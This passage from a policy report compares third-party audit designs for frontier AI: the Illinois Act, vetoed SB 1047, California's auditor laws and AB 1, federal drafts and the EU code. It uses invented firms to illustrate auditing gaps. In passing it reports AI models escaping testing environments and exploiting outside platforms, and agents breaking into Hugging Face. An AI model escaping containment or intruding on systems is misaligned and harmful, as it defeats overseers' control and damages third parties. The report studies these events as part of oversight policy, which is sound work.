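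The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with "the requirements of this Section", meaning all of section 10. That section requires the developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and review it yearly. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and redact documents only on permitted grounds.

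Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor one way to examine the substance of a developer's safety claims. Suppose Alder announces that its model gives amateurs no meaningful help with biological weapons. The auditor would have to consider whether that was false. Alder could reply that it relied on its test, because the Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An auditor who knew laboratory work might answer that it was unreasonable to rely on a textbook quiz. But if Alder had said nothing about what its test showed, the auditor would have no statement to assess.

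The audit doesn't cover incident reports. Section 15 requires the company to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and section 20 contains the whistleblower protections. An auditor can check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework, but doesn't have to check whether it met the state's deadline.

**Who may be the auditor.** The Act requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting safety experts but, read literally, does not require any of those experts to work on the audit. California's deleted clause was stricter because it required the experts for the audit itself. However, the report must list everyone involved, so readers could see if the experts were missing.

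The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether consulting fees from the developer do, and these could be far larger than the audit fee. The ban applies to the developer and the auditing firm, while the firm's individual staff only have to disclose their conflicts in the report. No state body approves the auditor beforehand.

Auditors' work must also be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". US accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean an established set of rules on financial audits, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent yet.

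**Security conditions.** The developer's right to restrict copying and note-taking is sensible, given how much a stolen model could be worth and how dangerous some test results are. But the Act does not expressly require the conditions to be proportionate. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of log entries with a framework. The auditor's main protection is the general right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The report must also describe its methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so the auditor could at least record the restrictions there.

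An Illinois auditor's conclusion depends on what counts as having "substantially complied" and what counts as a "material" deviation, and the Act defines neither term. Birch, the invented company, skipped two quarterly reviews and had its safety officer sign off on a model three days after launch. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to report every instance of noncompliance they found. An Illinois auditor would probably call the skipped reviews material, but could treat the late signature as a slip and leave it out. The Illinois wording does have the advantage of requiring an overall conclusion, whereas an SB 1047 auditor could have described the company's efforts without giving one.

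The emergency management agency and the attorney general get the same redacted copy of the report as the public. Both offices can also request access to the report, but that access is subject to the same permitted redactions, so it seems to add nothing to the copy they already have. The May 11 draft would have let them see almost everything on request.

Section 15(f) makes this stranger by exempting unredacted audit reports "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from the state's freedom of information law, although the Act never requires a developer to give either of them one. The amendment that narrowed officials' access also added this exemption, so it isn't left over from the earlier draft. Perhaps the drafters expected the attorney general to obtain full reports in lawsuits. But the attorney general would first need grounds to sue, and the useful evidence might be redacted.

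### Illinois compared with SB 1047

The table compares the vetoed bill with the three later versions of the audit duty.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 clause (deleted 2025) | Illinois Act (enacted 2026) | New York verification bills (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Frontier developers with over $100 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers under the RAISE Act |
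| Audits begin | January 2026 | January 2030 | January 2028 | 30 days after the bill becomes law, or after the RAISE Act takes effect if later |
| What the auditor checks | The bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | The developer's own framework | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, redactions and statements about risk |
| Vague promises | Framework must be clear enough to check | Auditor lists unclear passages | No specific rule | Verifier reports where more detail is needed |
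| Conflicts of interest | Left to state regulations | Auditor must be "independent" | No financial interest either way, no fee tied to the result | Much the same until 2029, then accreditation rules too |
| State control of auditors | Binding audit rules | None | None | Accreditation from 2029 |
| What officials can see | Full report on demand | Auditor's summary | Redacted report | Full report on request |
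| What the public sees | Redacted report | Aggregated information | Summary and redacted report | Verifier's summary |
| Sanctions on auditors | Penalties for knowing misrepresentation | Fine of up to $10,000 | None in the Act | Loss of accreditation |

As written, the Illinois statute is clearly stricter about independence than SB 1047, which would have left such rules to a state agency. But no Illinois agency is responsible for clarifying the statute, so the meaning of "financial interest" will depend on auditors' usual practice until a court or the legislature settles it.

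The duties an auditor checks are much looser in Illinois than under SB 1047. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The Illinois Act contains neither duty. The framework it requires must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics, and a company can describe a poor approach completely and honestly. SB 1047's auditor at least arguably had a duty to report that Alder's test was inadequate, whereas an Illinois auditor would most likely give Alder a clean report.

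The Illinois Act's failure to address vague promises is a bigger gap than it may seem. The other three designs each deal with them in some way, either by requiring a checkable framework or by having the auditor point out the unclear parts. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor may recommend improvements to the company's processes for ensuring compliance, and a determined one could use that to criticize the drafting, but the audit still poses little risk to a company that promises little.

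Officials also see less than under SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general demand the full report and compare it with the public one. In Illinois, the developer's redactions apply to everyone outside the company except the auditor who wrote the report. The developer has to describe and justify what it removes, which should discourage the worst abuses, but the Act gives no official the right to check what was removed.

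Together, these differences make the Illinois mandate weaker than SB 1047's. The independence rules make honest reporting by the auditor more likely, but the law requires less, so even a fully independent auditor has fewer possible breaches to report. The Illinois mandate also has narrower coverage, because a company with a very expensive model and little revenue doesn't need an audit there but would have needed one under SB 1047.

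The Illinois law could still have effects outside the state. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a de facto national standard, since the developers operate in all three states. Illinois requires frameworks to cover the same ten topics as California, and California also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a company can use the same document in both states. If an Illinois auditor reports that a company violated its framework, California's attorney general can read the report on the company's website, so California may still get some of the benefit of the audit requirement it removed.

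### When a federal law can replace the Illinois audit

At the signing, Governor Pritzker complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. If Congress enacts a federal law, Section 17 of the Act lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by complying with the federal one.

Illinois's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, designates federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. Each must set rules for reporting critical safety incidents that are at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, though the reports needn't go to Illinois. Each must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to Illinois's law. Finally, each must require independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident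 reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

A developer can choose to follow the federal standard by declaring this to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as complying with the state Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the Illinois Act. The developer can later withdraw the declaration and return to the state's rules.

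The audit condition was also added during those eight days in May. The first draft let a federal law replace only the incident-reporting section, so that law didn't need to require audits. The second draft let a federal law replace the whole Act. Without the new condition, a developer could have escaped its audit by declaring that it followed a federal reporting rule.

The condition doesn't quite match the Illinois audit requirement. A federal law must provide for audits of incident reporting, which section 10(d) leaves out, while the Illinois auditor must assess internal controls, which section 17 doesn't mention by name. The agency will have to decide how closely a federal audit must match the Illinois one. A federal law that required the same transparency and incident reports but no audit would not qualify, and large developers would still need an annual audit under Illinois law unless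 Congress also preempted it.

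## Other designs: voluntary verification, federal audits, European rules and evaluators inside companies

In Illinois, a developer picks its own auditor, who reports once a year and mostly checks whether the company kept its promises. Lawmakers elsewhere have adopted or proposed other arrangements. In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Members of Congress have proposed that the federal government license auditors or put its own evaluators inside AI companies. The European Union asks developers to let outsiders test their models. A California bill introduced in December would have the state assign evaluators to the largest developers.

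### California regulates the auditors first

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on third-party AI auditors on September 9 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Senate Bill 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

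AB 1405, the simpler of the two, requires the Government Operations Agency to set up the registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the definition as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That describes a compliance audit but not obviously a model evaluation, so a group like METR could probably keep testing what models can do without registering. But a firm that checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, as SB 53 requires developers to do, would have to register.

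The law also sets standards for auditors' independence and transparency, so it is fairly strict on auditors, but it demands little of developers. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but gives no state body control over who performs them.

The digest of the enacted law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines a verification organization by its expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so. This makes the work closer to an adequacy review than to a check on whether developers kept their promises. The same agency must set up the selection process by January 1, 2028, and each designated organization will report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 to speed this up, and Moses gives the new deadline for the designation criteria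 as May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory one.

Until late in the process, the state was also going to write the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a version of the bill in which a seven-member commission would have published two kinds. "Minimum compliance standards" would have shown whether a system met California law, and "advanced safety standards" would have shown whether it did substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge auditing methods for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

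Lawmakers removed the commission and the state-written standards on August 24. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the change in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill. Under the amended text, working groups help identify standards that exist or are in development, and each applicant tells the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs technical experts and manages conflicts of interest. The Alliance complained that the bill does not require minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independent validation of the applicant's methods.

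That criticism is fair. An applicant could propose to measure biological risk with the textbook quiz that Alder, the invented company from earlier, relied on. The statute would not rule this out, but the agency could if it wrote demanding criteria. SB 1047 would similarly have left the quality of audits to the same agency.

### What a voluntary audit counts for in court

A developer might still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. Under SB 813, if someone claims that the development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, whether an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, in the words Moses quotes.

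In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The clause lets the court consider the audit in deciding this, but the audit isn't conclusive. Suppose a victim of a biological attack sues Alder. Alder shows that a designated organization reviewed its model and approved its safeguards. The victim's lawyers reply that the reviewer looked only at a textbook quiz and ignored the model's skill at rescuing failed experiments. A jury could side with either party. If the reviewer had instead criticized the quiz and Alder had released the model anyway, the report would probably be the victim's best evidence.

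Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more. In spring 2025, it gave them "civil immunity" for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption, so courts would assume the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers then dropped the presumption too, as the bill's digests in CalMatters show.

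Dropping immunity was sensible because a company that can get immunity through certification has a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. The people its product injures would then suffer for the certifier's carelessness. But weaker protection also gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary review.

The Business Software Alliance has the opposite worry, that once courts may consider audits, companies will feel obliged to get them to protect themselves, and voluntary audits will become a "de facto expectation". It wanted the bill to state that the absence of an audit can't establish negligence by itself. It also complained, with some justification, that the bill doesn't specify who decides that a standard is "identified" or how a court should tell whether the standard applies to a particular system.

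It's hard to predict whether the clause will encourage audits. An audit may reassure a jury, but it also creates a written record of the auditor's criticisms, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against one. The clause appeals more to developers that expect a good report, so the companies that most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one.

The industry split over the two laws. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both, according to the news service MLex (2026), although the Alliance lists OpenAI among its members. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He described California's laws as useful in the meantime.

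Few people expect the system to stay voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, speaking to CIO Dive, called it a first step toward an ecosystem with "more required or expected audits". Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programs on auditing and verification, MLex reports. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models, but the House version of the bill lacks it and the session ends on January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

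### Federal auditors and federal evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft's audit duty, as summarized in the California committee's July analysis, is much stricter than the Illinois one.

Under the draft, a large frontier developer would have to retain a federally licensed verification organization twice a year. (SB 813 uses the same term, but its scheme is voluntary.) The organization would continually verify the developer's compliance with the Act and assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate. Alder could not satisfy that auditor just by following its own framework. The developer would have to provide timely access to unredacted materials, records and staff.

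Under the federal draft, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and it could suspend or revoke a license. The Center would also receive the audit results and could refer problems to the attorney general. In Illinois, officials get only a redacted report, and nobody can disqualify a bad auditor. But the public might learn less under the federal draft, because the Center's periodic reports would give only aggregate findings.

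In July the same two members introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. It would have required transparency and third-party audits. MLex reports that the bill's preemption clause would have overridden state laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about frontier risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

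Preemption appeals to developers because it replaces several slightly different state audits with a single national one. But it also prevents states from requiring more if the federal audit turns out to be weak. The clause would have threatened New York's pending verification bills. Its effect on Illinois is harder to predict, because Governor Pritzker signed that state's law the same month and lawyers could have argued over whether the law's obligations were "new".

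Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, the regulator would have to justify each decision case by case, so the bill could be very strict or very lenient depending on who runs the office.

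Unless federal law preempts state law, a developer could have to answer to both federal and state reviewers. Government evaluations alone would not exempt it from the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it includes comparable independent audits.

Transformer describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would replace private auditors for part of the work. Because the government would pay them, they wouldn't depend on the developer for next year's contract, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Illinois design. But they might not be competent, and the government might not want to hear bad news. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in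 the middle of 2028, about half a year after the Illinois audit duty.

Transformer also covers Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This requirement resembles the certificate that SB 1047 briefly required in June 2024, and under it the result of a review would matter far more than any annual report does. None of these federal proposals has become law.

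Anthropic proposed a different role for outside evaluators in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California committee quotes at length. Developers would regularly engage an independent evaluator to review their risk reports, the documents in which they argue that their models' risks are acceptable. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models and question the company. It would then publish its own review, covering the rigor of the analysis, the redactions and any disagreement with the company's overall estimate of the risk.

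The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. That is an advantage over Illinois, where the developer redacts the report and publishes it itself. Anthropic's framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that an evaluator would not depend on any one developer. A company that proposes rules for itself will tend to propose rules it can accept, but these would be harder to satisfy than the Illinois audit.

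### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can show compliance by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with comments from industry and civil society.

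Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in July 2025, still has to show regulators in some other way that it meets the duties behind the code.

The code's chapter on safety and security calls for signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. The evaluators test the model for the systemic risks that the developer has identified, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but don't audit whether the company followed its procedures. They need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and proper security for what they learn. The developer chooses them and must give them adequate access, information and time.

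Their reports, or summaries of them, go to the EU's AI Office as part of a larger report on the model. If the developer used no outside evaluator, it has to explain why one of the code's two exceptions applied.

A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. Without this exception, every small update would need a new round of testing. But the developer makes the comparison itself. Alder might find that its new model scores no higher than the old one on the textbook quiz and conclude that nothing has changed, although the new model is much better at troubleshooting experiments. Equal test scores are not enough under the code, since the developer must also consider new risk scenarios and relevant technical differences between the models. How well this requirement works depends on whether the AI Office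 questions the developer's comparison.

The other exception applies when a developer starts looking for a qualified evaluator early but can't appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. The Illinois Act has no similar exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

This seems a reasonable answer to a shortage of evaluators, provided the shortage is real. But a developer could create a shortage by offering so little time or access that no serious group would accept the work, so the AI Office would need to examine the terms the developer offered as well as its search for evaluators.

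Under the code, some outside scrutiny continues after release. Signatories are supposed to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The second version is useful because refusals of dangerous requests can obscure what a model is able to do. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt here too.

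A European evaluator might therefore catch Alder's mistake, if it understood laboratory work and tested for the right thing. It would probably miss the skipped reviews at Birch, the invented company with the harmless model, because a model evaluation doesn't check who signed what and when. An Illinois auditor would be more likely to catch Birch's skipped reviews and miss Alder's mistake.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

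In his September executive order, Newsom also asked for advice on mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdowns. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom released it on November 18.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, says the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

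All this would go well beyond SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Baseline standards for everyone address his complaint that the bill ignored smaller models, but somewhat disregard his complaint about stringent standards for basic uses. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms as the reason for urgency.

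It also reverses lawmakers' August decision to remove state-written standards from SB 813. Under such standards, a verifier could fault a weak framework even if the company had followed it perfectly. But independent testing for "all AI companies" would be a heavy burden if a legislature applied it equally to Google and to a start-up with a narrow product, so the burden would depend largely on how a bill scaled the requirement.

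The recommendations have no legal force, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### AB 1 and evaluators assigned by the state

Bauer-Kahan introduced the first bill to follow, Assembly Bill 1, on December 7. The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act would amend SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it would put large frontier developers under the independent oversight of "state-assigned embedded evaluators". Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly privacy committee, which added audit mandates to both SB 1047 and SB 53, but this bill proposes evaluators instead of an annual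 audit.

The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill but expects some technical fixes. At the $2-an-hour chip price used earlier for SB 1047, a training run of that size costs only about $5.6 million, so many more companies could cross the threshold.

Most of them would not get an evaluator, because the strongest duties apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A spending threshold would cover well-funded companies with few sales, which Illinois's revenue threshold excludes, though it may lead to some disputes over which spending counts as frontier research.

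AB 1 would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. An evaluator already working inside the company could review that assessment in time for the company to act on it, whereas an annual auditor could arrive months after the release. At Alder, the evaluator might see the textbook quiz when the biology team first proposed it and ask why it contained nothing about failed experiments.

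The evaluator's criticism would not necessarily stop the model, however. The bill would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one, but a poor test is not yet an incident. Unless a finding can lead to a measure short of an emergency order, Alder might carry on despite the criticism.

Having the state assign the evaluator fixes another weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a company can choose a lenient auditor. The company could still be uncooperative, and an evaluator who spends years among the same engineers may come to share their views. An evaluator who is always present is also exposed to more secrets than one who visits once a year and whom the developer can forbid to take notes.

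The bill's supporters say developers' own reports are not enough. Bauer-Kahan's office notes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. AB 1 would require these incidents to be reported within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. An on-site evaluator might also notice an incident that the company had failed to report. The Illinois auditor has no duty to look for unreported incidents.

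Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas co-authored Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring it. But Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and that an earlier start would generally need a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers. If AB 1 passed in 2027 on the normal schedule, it would take effect in January 2028, the same month the Illinois audit duty begins.

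### The designs compared

The table applies five of the six questions about strictness from the start of the report, omitting the one on penalties. The federal row uses the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. AB 1 is the strictest on timing and on the choice of reviewer. The federal draft's periodic audit is the most demanding because it covers both compliance and adequacy. The European code's computing-power threshold is a tenth of Illinois's, but the code lets developers choose their evaluators and allows exceptions.

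| | Who is covered | What the outsider measures | How often | What the outsider sees | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | Yearly | Unredacted materials, as necessary | The developer |
| Illinois Act (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's own framework | Yearly | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security conditions | The developer, with limits on financial ties |
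| California SB 813 (enacted 2026) | No one is obliged to take part | Risks, using the organization's own methods and identified standards | When the developer asks | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer, from organizations the state has designated |
| Federal draft (June 2026) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and adequacy of the developer's safety measures | Twice a year, with ongoing verification | Unredacted materials, records and staff | The developer, from federally licensed organizations |
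| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | The model's systemic risks | For each new model, with two exceptions; some access after release | The model, including versions with few safeguards, and related information | The developer |
| California AB 1 (introduced December 2026) | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | The developer's handling of catastrophic risk | Continuously | The company from the inside | The state |

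## The case that mandatory audits are too strict

Trade associations have written most of the letters against the audit bills. They wrote mainly about liability, coverage and trade secrets in their letters on the California bills of 2024 and 2025, but concentrated on the audit clause when Illinois considered SB 315 in 2026.

### What opponents attacked in each bill

By June 18, 2024, nineteen organizations had registered opposition to SB 1047 and two more opposed it unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They included groups outside the AI industry, such as the California Land Title Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, objected to "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" and feared that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. Its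 objections almost certainly did not concern mandatory audits, because the committee added those only at its hearing that day.

Something similar happened with SB 53, which the Chamber's coalition wrote about in July 2025, before the committee added the 2030 audit clause, and again in September, after lawmakers had removed the clause. In the September letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, the coalition complained about coverage, whistleblower rules and a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". Neither letter explains why lawmakers dropped the audits.

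Other critics opposed all state rules, or all rules on models. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article on the state's 2025 laws, quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane arguing against "a patchwork of state or local regulations". Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted states to target harmful uses and "not dictate how technologists build technology". Both were criticizing SB 53, which became law without an audit requirement, so their objections apply to almost any state law on AI models. President Trump also warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were doing so anyway.

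The Illinois letters are much better evidence of what people dislike about audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) devoted its veto request to audits (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). NetChoice (2026), another technology trade group, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the whole bill, but would settle for striking section 10(d), the audit clause, if he saw merit in the rest.

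The companies that would face the audits did not all agree with these groups. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315. Requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI and Senate Republicans helped shape the May amendment that rewrote the audit clause (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). On the other side, the Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners (WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*), though they may not all have opposed the audits. NetChoice says in its letters that its views are not necessarily those of its members.

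### "It sets an impossible one"

NetChoice's Amy Bos made the fullest case against SB 315's audit clause, Section 10(d), in testimony to an Illinois House committee on May 26 (Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The clause requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has written such standards for frontier model safety, and nobody certifies the auditors. A developer must therefore hire an auditor it can't show is qualified, for work that nobody has defined, or risk penalties of up to $3 million.

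Bos said opponents' objection was "not a complaint that the market needs time to develop". The veto letter a week later stated more bluntly that the bill "does not raise the bar; it sets an impossible one." Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

CCIA predicted that audits would be inconsistent and would burden companies without helping anyone, which it called "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to find out first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep them consistent, and whether it should license them. Virginia has ordered a similar study, in which its technology department will also examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and what it would cost the state to oversee the auditors.

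Supporters mostly reply that the delay until 2028 leaves enough time. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the opponents' argument "weak" because of this delay. The center also expects the mandate itself to speed up the growth of auditing expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available at roughly a year and a half.

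Bos anticipated this reply, and the delay only partly resolves her objection. Illinois gave no agency the job of preparing the audit market in the meantime. Unlike the European code, the Illinois law makes no exception for a shortage of auditors, so the requirement takes effect in January 2028 even if they are not ready.

Still, "impossible" is too strong for what Illinois requires. The auditor mainly checks whether a company kept its own written promises, which auditors in other fields do routinely. The law firm Akerman describes the bill as "intentionally modest". An auditor doesn't need a national standard for AI safety to establish whether Birch, the invented company with the harmless model, skipped its quarterly reviews. Judging the quality of a biology test is far harder, but Illinois doesn't clearly require auditors to do that.

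Bos also told the committee that the bill banned the release of models posing "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01%. The text before the House contained no such ban. SB 1047 did, and hers would have been a good question about that bill. NetChoice left this argument out of its veto letter.

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made a milder request in a letter to the Senate sponsor, asking Illinois to wait and evaluate the results of the California and New York laws first. Neither law requires audits, so their results would not show how well required audits work.

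A feasibility study makes more sense, but Bos wanted audits to begin only after a study was complete and someone had built the missing institutions. That would give a developer that dislikes audits a reason not to help build those institutions. Illinois could have avoided this problem by fixing the date and letting an agency postpone it once, for a stated reason. As it is, the legislature would have to pass another law to postpone the audits.

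### Laws that outlast their methods

Researchers keep changing how they test AI models, and a law can tie companies to older methods. Anthropic urged caution for this reason in 2024 and wanted prototypes before fixed standards, although it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually. "It's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", it wrote, in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its 2026 analysis of SB 813. The Chamber's coalition warned in its July 2025 letter on SB 53 that a published protocol could tie a developer to one safeguard after a better one had appeared.

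Alder, the invented company, promises in its framework to run a textbook biology quiz before each release. Two weeks before a launch, its biologists devise a test of how well the model troubleshoots failed experiments. If Alder runs only the new test, it breaks its promise. But it could run both, since the quiz takes little effort, or change the framework. California's SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Illinois based its law on the same template. Even if Alder did neither, the Illinois auditor would have to report the reasons for a material deviation, and a better test is a good reason.

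So the Illinois audit doesn't lock in much. A state standard that named particular tests would lock in more, even with the yearly review that an earlier version of SB 813 required. NetChoice's complaint and the Chamber's conflict here, because the more precisely a state defines the audit, the sooner the definition goes out of date. A state could reduce the problem by specifying what a test must cover, such as practical laboratory work, and letting the developer choose the test. But the auditor would then have to use more judgment, which NetChoice would also dislike.

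Anthropic no longer thinks the government should wait. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to be able to block the release of models that fail. His reason, at least in the quoted passages, is that the risks are "clearly here". That could be true even if the methods are still immature, so Anthropic may have been right in 2024 about how little anyone knew and may also be right that waiting has since become more dangerous than acting.

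### The same work for several states

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The Business Software Alliance made the same complaint about California's new rules for auditors, telling MLex that a separate state regime "adds fragmentation". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Illinois lawmakers that the audit clause broke an initial principle that three states would follow one framework in the first year of frontier AI legislation.

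Developers currently face only one audit mandate, so they don't have to duplicate audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "essentially a national framework". State requirements can differ without conflicting. For example, California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours, so a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

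The audits could become harder to combine from 2029, when California's registration rule begins and New York's pending bills would require state accreditation. A firm auditing one developer for all three states might have to meet three sets of rules on independence and expertise.

A firm auditing the same developer for both New York and Illinois could reuse most of its work, because the interviews and records would be largely the same. But the reports would differ, since New York's bills cover redactions and public statements and Illinois's law covers internal controls. Developers would probably have more trouble with the small number of firms eligible to write both reports than with the cost of a second one. States could solve this by accepting each other's auditors. Illinois already lets a comparable federal law substitute for its own, but section 17 does not extend this to another state's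 audit.

### Start-ups and the $500 million threshold

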